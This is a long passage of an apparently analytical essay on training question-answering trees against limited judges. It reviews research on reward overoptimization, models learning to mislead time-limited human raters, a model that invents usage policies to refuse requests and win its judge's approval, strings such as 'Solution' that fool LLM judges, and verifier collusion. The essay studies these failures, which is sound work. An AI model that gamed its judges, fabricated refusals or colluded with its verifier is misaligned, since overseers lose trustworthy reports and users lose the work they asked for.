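William_S agreed and thought both of his updates had the problem. In the original post, he had also warned that a long series of updates could make X behave very differently from the people whose demonstrations it started from.

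Wei Dai suspected that models had seldom exploited their judges mainly because developers hadn't yet trained them with enough computation. Training that stops early is a mild form of optimization, and he didn't want to rely on developers continuing to do so. Researchers have since measured the effects of training for longer.

However, X doesn't need a long search to find surface features that win approval. On the first day of training, it may well write "all forty routers are secure" without having checked them all. If the parent approves of that sentence and can't test it, X has already found a weakness in the parent's judgment.

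### Selection without bad intent

A model can learn to exploit its judge without trying to deceive anyone. Wentworth illustrates this with a company that puts would-be managers through exercises, simulations and tests, and promotes those who do best. Within a few years, the top scorers are good at gaming the tests rather than at managing.

Wentworth describes two remedies, loosely named after rival schools of ancient Chinese thought. His Confucians want candidates too virtuous to game the tests, while his Legalists want tests that nobody can game. He argues that the Confucian remedy would fail even if every candidate were perfectly honest, because some would still happen to act in ways that the tests overrate, and the company would promote too many of them.

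Training selects among X's answers in the same way. X's wording is partly random, so a report on the routers may happen to leave out the sentence about the unchecked passwords. If the parent rates this report higher, the update makes the omission more likely next time. This can happen even if X has no information about what the parent can see or whether there is a parent at all.

One commenter described hiring at charities where applicants want the job only if they are the best person for it. Nobody there tries to trick the interviewer, but it is still hard to measure who would do the job well. Similarly, even if the children in a tree were honest, the parent would still have to tell good reports from ones that only read well, and training would still follow her mistaken judgments.

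Another commenter complained that Wentworth's advice to fix the rules was like telling programmers to write correct software. Wentworth strongly agreed. He had shown that bad rules cause trouble without bad people, but not how to find better rules. A third commenter noted that the trouble occurs in cases nobody checks, and asked whether Wentworth was just proposing to check more thoroughly. That would be little help to a parent who delegated the routers because she had no time to check them.

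Wentworth acknowledged that intentions can matter because training never tries every possible model. If people rarely exploit a rule by accident, or do so only slightly, excluding people who would exploit it on purpose can help a lot. Missing caveats and overconfident phrases often arise by accident, so good intentions in X would do little to stop training from selecting for them. An argument built around one parent's blind spots is much less likely to arise by accident, so X's aims would matter more there.

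### Why Ought and Christiano still favoured approval training

Ought and Christiano both knew about these problems but moved towards approval training anyway, largely because imitation can go wrong when a model cannot do what it is supposed to imitate. Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can make the pile collapse just as the person does.

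By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best if it fails every time, because the person fails in 5% of trials but never stacks the blocks slowly. Approval training would push the robot toward stacking slowly, which is the right behaviour, because anyone rating it would prefer a slow success to a collapse.

A weak X has a similar problem with routers. Admitting "I could not interpret the file" is its equivalent of stacking slowly, and plain imitation trains the admission away. Under approval training, a parent who values the admission can reward it. But the parent in the confidence example rated hedged answers lower, so her X would lose the admission under either method.

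Christiano also argued that copying an expert's behaviour exactly is usually harder than solving the expert's task, and that an approximate copy may lose the properties that made the original good. *Against mimicry* describes maximization as a sensible response and the only one that people really understood at the time. Christiano still thought it was worth looking for a better form of imitation, because maximization has its own problems.

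Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains why the organisation stopped asking people to break down tasks and started asking them to break down the evaluation of finished answers. Where experts can already answer a question well, it makes sense to use their answers as they are. Evaluating an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku. Trees that produced answers had also become extremely large. Finally, if a model can't copy a demonstration exactly, it can learn from an evaluation, but not from the demonstration, which deviations would be better.

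The last reason is the same as Christiano's and seems the strongest. Tree size is a weak reason, since Ought's evaluation trees also grew too large until Ought had the two experts agree to follow a single branch and concede the rest. The Sudoku comparison doesn't fit the routers very well either. Anyone who knows the rules can check a finished Sudoku in a minute, but "the routers are safe" is hard to check even for someone who could have done the inspection.

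Ought asked what would happen if the experts cared only about their score, which might be money for a person or a reward signal for a model. It aimed to build a judge good enough that such experts would be as helpful as people who wanted to help. People played the experts in Ought's experiments, but Ought planned to have a model eventually supply both answers, with the judge's choice between them as its reward. Ought thought real systems would probably combine this with trees that produce answers.

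William_S leaned towards imitation where possible, although he found the approval version easier to test with people. Wei Dai was not persuaded by the move to approval. He thought the problems of imitation might be less serious and easier to solve than the problem of judges being exploited, and was surprised by how little people had discussed this. Christiano answered that designers would have to fix the judge's weaknesses anyway, because parents in an imitating tree also search for good answers.

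Christiano's answer is convincing for trees whose parents search hard, but less so for a parent with an ordinary preference for confident reports. That preference shapes X's style under approval training but not under plain imitation, so approval training needs a better judge. Ought did not yet have one. In its film-review experiment, Ought (2020) found that judges disagreed so much that the method was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

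## Experiments in which models were optimized against limited judges

To find out how training against a weak judge affects answers, researchers need a second measure of quality that isn't used in the training. They can then see whether quality rises, stays the same, or falls as the judge's ratings rise. These experiments use one model and one judge, not a question-answering tree. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer and then train a language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

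### How far a model can move before quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgments was too expensive. They used this "gold" model to label which of two answers was better. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels and optimized a language model's answers against these proxies. They treated the gold model's score as the true quality of an answer.

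They optimized by best-of-n, with up to 60,000 draws, and by reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), the average of log(p_new(a) / p_old(a)) over the answers a that the optimized system gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it depends only on the number of draws:

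KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The fitted curves use its square root, d. Sixteen draws give a d of about 1.35, a thousand give 2.43, and sixty thousand still only 3.16. If R is the gold score relative to the starting model, the curves are

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how much optimization improves quality at first, and β how fast the gains turn into losses. Both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 draws, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000.

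A single run can thus produce two of the possible outcomes. The proxy's score and the quality of the answers rise together up to the peak, after which the score keeps rising while quality falls. Larger proxies had a smaller β and led to better answers, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons judged barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one. Its quality peaked at almost the same distance, and it exploited the proxy no more than the smaller model.

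Normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in quality, because quality keeps rising when errors are normal, as in the calculation about the best of a million router reports. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for quality. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data without deriving an explicit law for its effect. The curves therefore don't show how many of a parent's ratings a given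 amount of training requires.

In a tree, the gold model would correspond to the parent, and the proxy to a reward function learned from her ratings. The curves show how X can diverge from what she prefers. If she prefers a confident wrong report, the curves show giving her one as an improvement. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out cases in which raters choose something that only appears to be what they want.

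### When the better judge is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues used a similar design with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in text before it scores an answer from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to predict its scores, then trained language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters against those judges for up to 1,200 steps.

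Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. After training, the two types of judge differed fairly little in how well they agreed with the gold judge. But models optimized against the judges that reasoned reached very high gold scores, while optimizing against the others repeated the 2022 pattern, in which the training reward kept rising as the gold score began to fall.

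Those scores were worthless because the model, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse a request as a violation of the usage policy, invent a policy to fit the request, and add that the refusal was appropriate. This worked on gpt-oss-120b even though the researchers had added a rule against manipulative answers to its instructions. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

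A user who asked for a story got an invented policy instead. The researchers noticed only when they examined the answers themselves, because the scores alone suggested that quality had risen along with ratings. A child in the router tree might similarly reply that company rules forbid it to open the password files, quote an invented rule, and add that it was right to stop there. A parent who can't look up the rules might rate that reply above an honest partial report.

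The reasoning judges had this effect only if they had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning. Judges that scored without reasoning first did not, even when they were given the gold judge's grading criteria. Plausibly, a closer copy of the gold judge shares more of its blind spots, so tricks learned against the copy also work on the gold judge. If so, a learned reward that agreed more closely with the parent would protect X's answers from the reward's mistakes but not from the parent's.

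### People with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the outputs of models trained this way mislead people. In one task, 35 freelancers saw a long passage, a question about it with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of the answers. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

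The trained models had 7 billion parameters. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments of the same kind and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded any that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. They checked correctness independently with an answer key for the questions and full sets of tests, about 34 per problem, for the programs.

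| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Mistaken verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers became more convincing, but the models' accuracy barely changed. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than chance after the model was trained.

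The evaluators who judged programs were as careful with the trained model as with the untrained one, taking slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model wrote more tangled code, which people could hardly check except by running tests, and its faulty programs often passed the tests they wrote. One such program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. When answering questions, both models made up evidence, but people found the trained model's made-up evidence more persuasive.

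Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and argued that major bugs may account for much of the result. During training, the reward models for the questions were never given the passage, and the language model was given only its opening. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check and found that the opening was too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. In their runs of the original code, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. Reading closely would have gained it little reward, so it could increase its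 reward only by arguing better.

They then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model that reasoned before it answered, and the full passage for both model and judge. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy no longer fell but stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the experiment with the task-specific reward or the study with human judges. In the programming experiment, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that a 384-token limit on answers may have encouraged dense code, but they did not rerun the training.

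Wen told them that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in an earlier study had not seen all of it either. They replied that those judges had other sources of information. This is a convincing criticism of the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It matters less for a tree, since a parent often has to judge a report without the files behind it. The original setup is a poor model of a tree because the child also lacked the text, whereas the child with the routers can open every configuration file. Neither study tested the case closest to that one, in which the child can read everything and the judge sees only the answer.

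The repaired run shows that training against a limited judge can still produce better answers. Its reward model had learned only general preferences, but correct answers earned high rewards once both the child and the reward model could read the passage. With less text, the child had no good way to find the correct answer, and it learned little of use from the same kind of training.

### Longer and surer answers

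Wen and colleagues contrast their result with failures that people can easily spot. In one of their examples, from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a reward model learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and the language model trained against it wrote long answers of lower quality. Gao and colleagues also mention seeing optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

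A designer could respond by subtracting a penalty for length from the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a correction for length did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse. Length was probably only one of several features that the training exploited. Smaller models, and models that stayed closer to their starting point during training, relied more on simple features such as length.

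Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar effect with confidence. Reward models used in RLHF give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, regardless of their quality, so RLHF tends to make models overstate their confidence. The example of the 100 answers predicts this result for a parent who rewards a confident tone.

A model can become overconfident even when the judge doesn't prefer confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes training three small models on mathematics problems with different reward schemes. Qwen 2.5 3B became overconfident when the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Such a reward doesn't penalize a model for claiming certainty. Qwen was well calibrated when the reward was based on the Brier score, which penalizes the squared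 gap between stated confidence and the result. Other models and datasets mostly followed the same trend, except for one combination in which the model gave many answers in an invalid format. All these schemes need an answer key, which a parent doesn't have for the routers.

### Strings that pass for answers

In the most extreme exploits, the answers have no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a training run in which the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the trained model's attempt, and only had to say whether the attempt matched the correct answer. The trained model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had learned to write only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct.

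The researchers then gave ten such strings to other judges. On a set of school mathematics problems, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single blank space as correct 57.7% of the time. On an easier set, GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time. Averaged over all strings and datasets, the acceptance rate was 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges of 7 to 14 billion parameters made few such mistakes and judged ordinary answers well, but the mistakes became more common again at 32 and 72 billion. Letting the judge reason and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the rate for the 72-billion-parameter model to 50.9%, but raised it for the 7-billion-parameter model from 12.6% to 40.4%.

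A judge may have many such flaws, and a model in training will not exploit them all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one a model would exploit first. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with seven judges, and used a rule-based checker, hidden from the model, to record whether its answers were right. They based their prediction on exposure, which is how often the model writes a string multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

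Suppose that 4% of a model's answers consist of a single bracket, and the judge accepts this 63% of the time. In a training step with 256 answers, about 6.5 brackets (256 × 0.04 × 0.63) earn a reward. A string that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that the model writes in only 0.3% of its answers, earns fewer than one reward per step. The model should therefore learn to answer with the bracket first, even though the other string fools the judge more often.

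A string took over in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the string with the highest exposure took over first. That string was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12. In another test, the researchers made the judge reject a string that had won an earlier run. A different string took over instead, 10 or 20 steps later than the first one had. Similarly, if a parent learns to distrust the word "definitely", sub-answers might soon use "without question" instead.

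Exploits took hold only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same question, and if the judge accepts a share q of the eight, an accepted answer gets a push of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

The push is about 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% of answers, but only 0.7 if it accepts 64%. An empty answer that fools the judge is worth most when honest attempts usually fail. The cut passages in Wen and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect, because they left the model few honest ways to earn a reward.

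Several results limit the danger. One judge, xVerify, accepted no string on more than 0.4% of problems, and no run against it went wrong. Some other recent judges also have fewer gaps. At most one string passed Qwen3.8-27B on more than 1% of problems, although the related Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7%. Before training, such strings made up only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in the data. In three runs without planted strings, no such string took over within 300 steps. Larger models or longer training might turn out differently, since nobody reports having planted anything in the run that collapsed into "Solution".

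High accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect a judge from being exploited. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the other was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge also accepted more of the empty strings.

Models use confident wording far more often than a lone bracket, so if the argument from exposure applies here, a parent's preference for confidence should affect X's answers much sooner than any strange flaw in her judgment. But Lyu and colleagues did not test ordinary wording, and training has less variation to select from when most answers already share a feature.

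### From one judge to a tree

When a router question appears in training as a question in its own right, one parent rates one answer, much like the judges in these experiments. The experiments are good evidence that approval training can change answers in all the ways the earlier arithmetic allows. They also suggest that this training is likely to do harm when honest work seldom earns approval, when the parent readily accepts something the child already tends to write, and when training goes on for long.

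These experiments are poor evidence for how large the effect would be in a tree. None of the judges could ask a child a follow-up question, such as whether the passwords had been checked. The child's answer might expose a bad report, or it might be just as misleading, because the child would have learned from the same ratings. The judges also stayed fixed during training, whereas over repeated rounds in a tree the parent may change along with its children.

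In a single-level experiment, an accepted error also counts only once, while in a tree, answers higher up can build on it. Suppose that four of the forty router reports are wrong, and that a parent accepts wrong reports as often as people did in the first column of the table. If her mistakes are independent, her chance of catching all four falls from about 12% (0.59⁴) to about 1.5% (0.349⁴). Nobody has shown that those rates would apply to a tree, and a parent who compares the reports with each other might do better.

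A developer who trains a tree on questions that nobody can answer will have no hidden answer key to check accuracy against. In Chandna and colleagues' experiments, the reward rose during training in both the original setup, where accuracy slipped, and the repaired one, where accuracy climbed to 72%. Both runs would have looked like progress to someone who saw only the ratings.

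## What repeated rounds and deeper trees add

In iterated amplification, the model that learns to write the answers may also read them in the next round. Hubinger expects the human to drop out fairly quickly, because she is mostly useful at the start, before the model has learned to split questions properly. After that, he would have the model consult copies of itself, so the model would be both parent and child.

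A weakness in X's judgment is then also a weakness in its answers. If X rates a router report as complete without the passwords, it will leave them out as a child and fail to notice the omission as a parent. Training X on new answers also changes the parent, so the parent's preferences may shift from round to round.

Hubinger assumes that training is slow and continuous, so there is always an earlier model whose amplified version can oversee the current one. Another participant in the discussion doubted this, because people sometimes jump straight to a solution and a training algorithm might learn to do the same. Even if Hubinger is right, a capable enough overseer can still share the current model's blind spots, since the current model developed from the earlier one.

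### How errors multiply with depth

In the earlier example of 100 answers, X's confident answers ended up right 70% of the time, while the parent still assigned them an 86% chance of being right. If the parent needs three such sub-answers to all be right, its estimated chance of success is 0.86³ = 64%, but the actual chance is 0.7³ = 34%. If each of the three children relies on three answers of its own, the result depends on nine answers at the bottom of the tree. The estimated chance of success is then 26%, and the actual chance is 4%.

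With n answers at the bottom, the parent overestimates its chances by a factor of (0.86/0.7)ⁿ, which is about 1.2 for one answer, 1.9 for three and 6.4 for nine. So a misjudgment that hardly matters for a single report can make a deep tree's answer almost worthless.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every answer at the bottom has to be right, and that the nodes above neither add nor catch mistakes. Real trees may do better, because a parent that compares the router reports may notice a contradiction, and a rough count of unsafe routers can still be accurate enough if one report is wrong.

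The result also changes if copies of X make the same errors. In the extreme case, the nine answers are either all right or all wrong, and the tree succeeds 70% of the time instead of 4%. But a parent could then not catch a mistake by asking a second copy to check the first, because the second copy would repeat it.

### When voting among copies fails

Christiano pointed out in 2016 that dividing work among copies makes a system less reliable. If ten copies each fail 1% of the time and one failure spoils the result, the system fails almost 10% of the time. After several rounds, failure can become nearly certain even if it was extremely rare at first.

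His remedy is reliability amplification. Three copies discuss a question, each proposes an answer, and each votes for all the proposals it approves of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Suppose each copy goes wrong independently with a small probability ε. Two of the three go wrong about 3ε² of the time, which is rare enough to ignore if ε is small. Exactly one goes wrong about 3ε of the time, and what matters then is the probability w that its proposal wins anyway. The overall failure rate is roughly

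3εw + 3ε².

If ε is 1%, picking one of the three proposals at random (w = 1/3) gives a failure rate of about 1%, the same as a single copy. If the two good copies usually recognise the bad proposal, so that it wins only a tenth of the time, the rate falls to about 0.3%. Christiano hoped that good copies could do at least slightly better than chance, and that repeating the procedure would lower the failure rate further.

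A shared preference for a surface feature undermines this hope. If all three copies tend to choose confident reports and the wrong report is the most confident, w approaches 1 and the failure rate rises to about 3%, triple the rate without voting.

Voting also makes errors more likely on questions that most copies get wrong. If 70% of copies would call an unsafe router safe, a majority of three will do so 78% of the time. A commenter raised this objection, then concluded that the scheme was meant for failures that don't depend on the question. Christiano hopes to deal with failures that do depend on the question by breaking questions into simpler pieces. A weakness for confident wording is closer to this second kind, because every copy has it.

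Christiano described other limits himself. Ordinary fault-tolerant computing runs a calculation three times and takes the majority result, but two good reports may have little in common. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, all equally likely, and the copies with good answers can't agree, there may be no way to get the error rate below 1%. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others can also sway them. Copies that spend time criticising each other also have less time to answer the question. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but by no means certain, that the gains in reliability would be worth this loss of ability.

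He also noted that approval training is already somewhat protected against occasional failures. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and the overseer fails 1% of the time, the average rating of an answer changes by at most 0.01, so X should still avoid very bad answers. But even a slight preference for tidy answers affects every rating, so it doesn't average out.

### A preference that carries over between rounds

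*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, an early critique of Christiano's proposal, explains how a parent's preferences could accumulate. A human asks several copies of the current model for a plan and stops as soon as she sees one she likes. Distillation then produces a model that quickly comes up with plans she accepts. After a few more rounds, the critique argues, the model will be extremely good at manipulating her, and she may not notice because she relies on the same model to check. A bias the copies share is enough to cause this, even if they don't coordinate.

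One commenter replied that Christiano counts on each model to try to be helpful and keep the human in control, and hopes this attitude will survive and correct itself from round to round. That would help against deliberate manipulation, but less against missing caveats, which training can select for even when the children are honest.

The earlier filter, which kept 90% of confident reports and 60% of hedged ones, shows how fast a preference might build up. Each round multiplies the odds that a report sounds confident by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If half of the reports sound confident at the start, 60% do after one round, 69% after two, 88% after five and 98% after ten. The drift slows only because few hedged reports are left to remove.

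These figures assume that the parent's preferences stay the same, and they can't show how those preferences might change. When X is the parent, having been trained mostly on confident reports, it may reject more hedged ones because they look unusual. Or it may stop treating confidence as informative, which would stop the drift. If later parents came to prefer hedged reports, the drift would reverse.

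### Models that judge their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model learned from its own judgments and improved over successive rounds of training at both following instructions and judging answers. The paper describes these results as preliminary because there were only three rounds in a single setting and another language model, GPT-4, did some of the final evaluation. That is too few rounds to tell whether the gains would continue, and GPT-4 may share some of the trained model's preferences.

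*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to individual steps in mathematical reasoning. Over the rounds, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote fewer but longer steps, which the paper interprets as a sign of higher quality. This may be right, since the model also got better at mathematics, but a judge that favored long steps regardless of quality would also have made them longer.

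A model's judgment of itself can also be much simpler than a written verdict. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which the reward for an answer a to a question Q is the model's own log-probability for it:

r(a) = log p(a | Q).

This makes common answers more common. Suppose X writes "definitely safe" 60% of the time and "probably safe" 40% of the time, and that each round squares the odds between them. "Definitely safe" then appears 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This is useful if X's most common answer is usually correct, but it would also make X use its most common tone almost every time. This reward tends to favour short answers, because each added word can only lower the probability of the whole answer.

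*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's scores for its own rewrites with human ratings. GPT-3.5 commented on and scored each of 23 college application essays, then rewrote it in response to the comments, repeating the process for five rewrites. People with a background in the humanities rated every version by the same criteria. GPT-3.5's scores climbed well above the human ratings, which fell at the last rewrite. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. No training took place, so the loop alone produced the gap.

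The researchers suspect that the writer and the judge exploited the same shortcuts because they were the same model. This can't be the whole explanation, since another copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one version at a time, without the history, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and judge saw different numbers of earlier versions. In a plain tree, the parent doesn't see the child's workspace, which may give some protection that shared memory may remove.

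GPT-4 also gave its own essays inflated scores, but the human ratings rose again in the later versions. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, although two models from 2023 are weak evidence about current ones.

A parent that consults copies of itself may also favor their style, as the judges in *Play Favorites* favored answers from their own model family. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 84 selected works, describes a risk called verifier collusion, in which a judge and a trained model from the same family drift together until the judge's reward is no longer informative. The survey also lists communication padding, in which agents write longer messages because a judge scores them. It notes that most remedies for collusion are tests that reveal the drift but do not prevent it.

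*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of running such loops in business software, where one model rewrote an agent's instructions and a model judge scored the results. In one case, the judge gave too much weight to certain stock terms in explanations of faulty contract clauses. The optimizing model rewrote the instructions so that every explanation opened with those terms. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faults.

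Wahi also tried to improve a judge that scored code from 1 to 5. The judge had given a 4 to a library that contained hard-coded passwords and silently discarded errors, and had praised the error handling as defensive. At first, its scores exactly matched the reference scores for 25 of 54 collections of code. Wahi revised the judge's instructions four times, with stricter definitions, limits on the score for known faults, and a request to reason through a checklist. After each revision in turn, the number of matches was 24, 25, 24 and 23. In the sixth and last round, Wahi kept the scoring criteria the same but had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after, and the matches rose to 28.

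An improvement of three matches over the first round is small, and each round was run only once. A model also produced 39 of the 54 reference scores, after researchers tuned it to agree with human experts on the other 15. The four revisions that didn't help are at least as informative as the one that did, because they suggest that telling a model parent to ignore polish may have little effect on how it judges.

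Wahi's system had another model review each proposed change to the instructions. Six changes passed the review and then lowered the agent's results, in one case from a pass rate of 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer could read a change but not see its effects, much as a parent can read a report on routers without knowing whether the routers are safe. The study used models from only one family, so it can't show whether a reviewer from another family would have done better.

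### Trees with trained sub-agents

In 2021, OpenAI trained an early tree by teaching a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels. The model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised the summaries until it had one for the whole book. Raters had not read the whole book, so higher in the tree they had to compare each summary with the summaries below it. If an invented event got through the first layer, a rater at the second could mistake it for part of the plot. The finished summaries were mostly sensible, but matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books.

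Newer systems often train the sub-agents on something other than a parent's impression. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, train one model for every node in a tree and reward each node by

R = s + λ × (average s of its children),

where s measures whether a node succeeded at its task and λ sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. With λ = 0.4, a node that succeeds and has two successful children out of three receives 1 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 1.27. In a crafting game, s comes from an exact check, and the researchers set λ to zero. For questions about long transcripts, they used another model, GPT-5-mini, to judge the sub-agents.

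The trained agents solved harder tasks than those they had trained on, delegating up to ten levels deep. Errors therefore need not multiply as quickly as in the arithmetic above, at least on tasks like the crafting game, where a child either makes the item or doesn't. When a model judges the children, the bonus could cause a different problem by giving parents a reason to ask questions whose answers will satisfy the judge.

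Some designs reward one surface feature on purpose. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025), a sub-agent gets no reward if its report is in the wrong format, since the main agent must be able to read it. If the format is right, the reward also depends on whether the main agent's final answer is correct and on an assessment of the subtask. *BOAD* (2025) uses a separate model to judge whether each sub-agent contributed to a software task, and favours those with good records when it chooses a team.

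Training can still reward misleading reports when every sub-agent is rewarded for a correct final answer, rather than for a report the parent likes. If the main agent ignores a wrong report and answers correctly, the sub-agent that wrote it receives the same reward as the others. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, measured how this shared reward affects the reports. Their main agent searched the web with the help of sub-agents. An outside model, which had the correct answer and the sub-agent's evidence, labelled each report as helpful, neutral or harmful, with "harmful" meaning that the report made a confident and seriously misleading claim.

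| Training | Final answers right | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Main agent only, sub-agents fixed | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Both, same reward for all | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Both, reward filtered by report label | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% |

When only the main agent trained, the share of helpful reports hardly changed. When the sub-agents trained on the shared reward, that share fell by about six percentage points and the share of harmful reports rose slightly. The last method never rewards a harmful report for a success or penalizes a helpful one for a failure, and with it the helpful share rose and the harmful share fell. Training can therefore raise or lower the quality of sub-answers, depending on which reports it rewards.

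The same model also checked each report for supporting evidence before it reached the main agent. Between 10% and 14% of the reports were harmful despite this check, which fits the concern that a model overlooks its own mistakes. The outside judge could recognise the harmful reports partly because it had the correct answer, which a parent in a question-answering tree doesn't have.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that comes closest to having a parent reward its children. Before it delegates a subtask, the parent writes weighted criteria for success, which it can't change once the child starts. Another copy of the same model then scores the child's work by these criteria, and the weighted total becomes the child's reward.

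One model writes the criteria, does the work and scores it, so its scores could rise without any improvement in the work. To prevent this, the researchers don't let the task reward shape how the model writes criteria. Instead they have it attempt the same subtask several times, use a program or an outside judge to find out which attempts succeeded, and train it to write criteria that rank successes above failures. For a success with score s₁ and a failure with score s₂, the loss is

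max(0, δ − s₁ + s₂),

where δ is the margin by which the success should win. If a plain but correct attempt scores 0.6 and a polished failure scores 0.8, a margin of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.3. Criteria that reward polish are therefore penalised whenever they put a failure first.

On two text-based benchmarks, this method beat strong earlier recursive agents by an average of 5.4 and 13.1 percentage points. Criteria from a model without this training helped little and inconsistently. The result is encouraging for trees in which someone can verify a sample of the subtasks. But "the routers are safe" is hard to verify, and a developer who used the model's own opinion instead would bring back the risk the researchers wanted to avoid.

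None of these results compares the levels of a single tree. Wu and colleagues' figures are averages over reports to a main agent from one layer of sub-agents. When the same X answers at every level, any drift in its style happens between rounds of training, and depth determines how many of its errors could affect the final answer. The levels could still differ, because questions near the top are broader and harder to check. A developer could test for this by planting questions with known answers at several depths and recording, after each round, how often X's confident answers are right at each depth.

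## Ways to reduce the pressure

If planted questions show that X's confident reports are becoming less reliable, the developer can select less aggressively among answers, give the parent a better test, train an opponent to attack the answers, or hide some of their surface features from whoever rates them.

### Optimizing less

Wei Dai worried that a long search for high ratings would eventually find an answer that exploits the parent. A simple precaution is to penalize X for moving away from the model that learned from human demonstrations. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence from that model, X does best by giving each answer a with a probability proportional to

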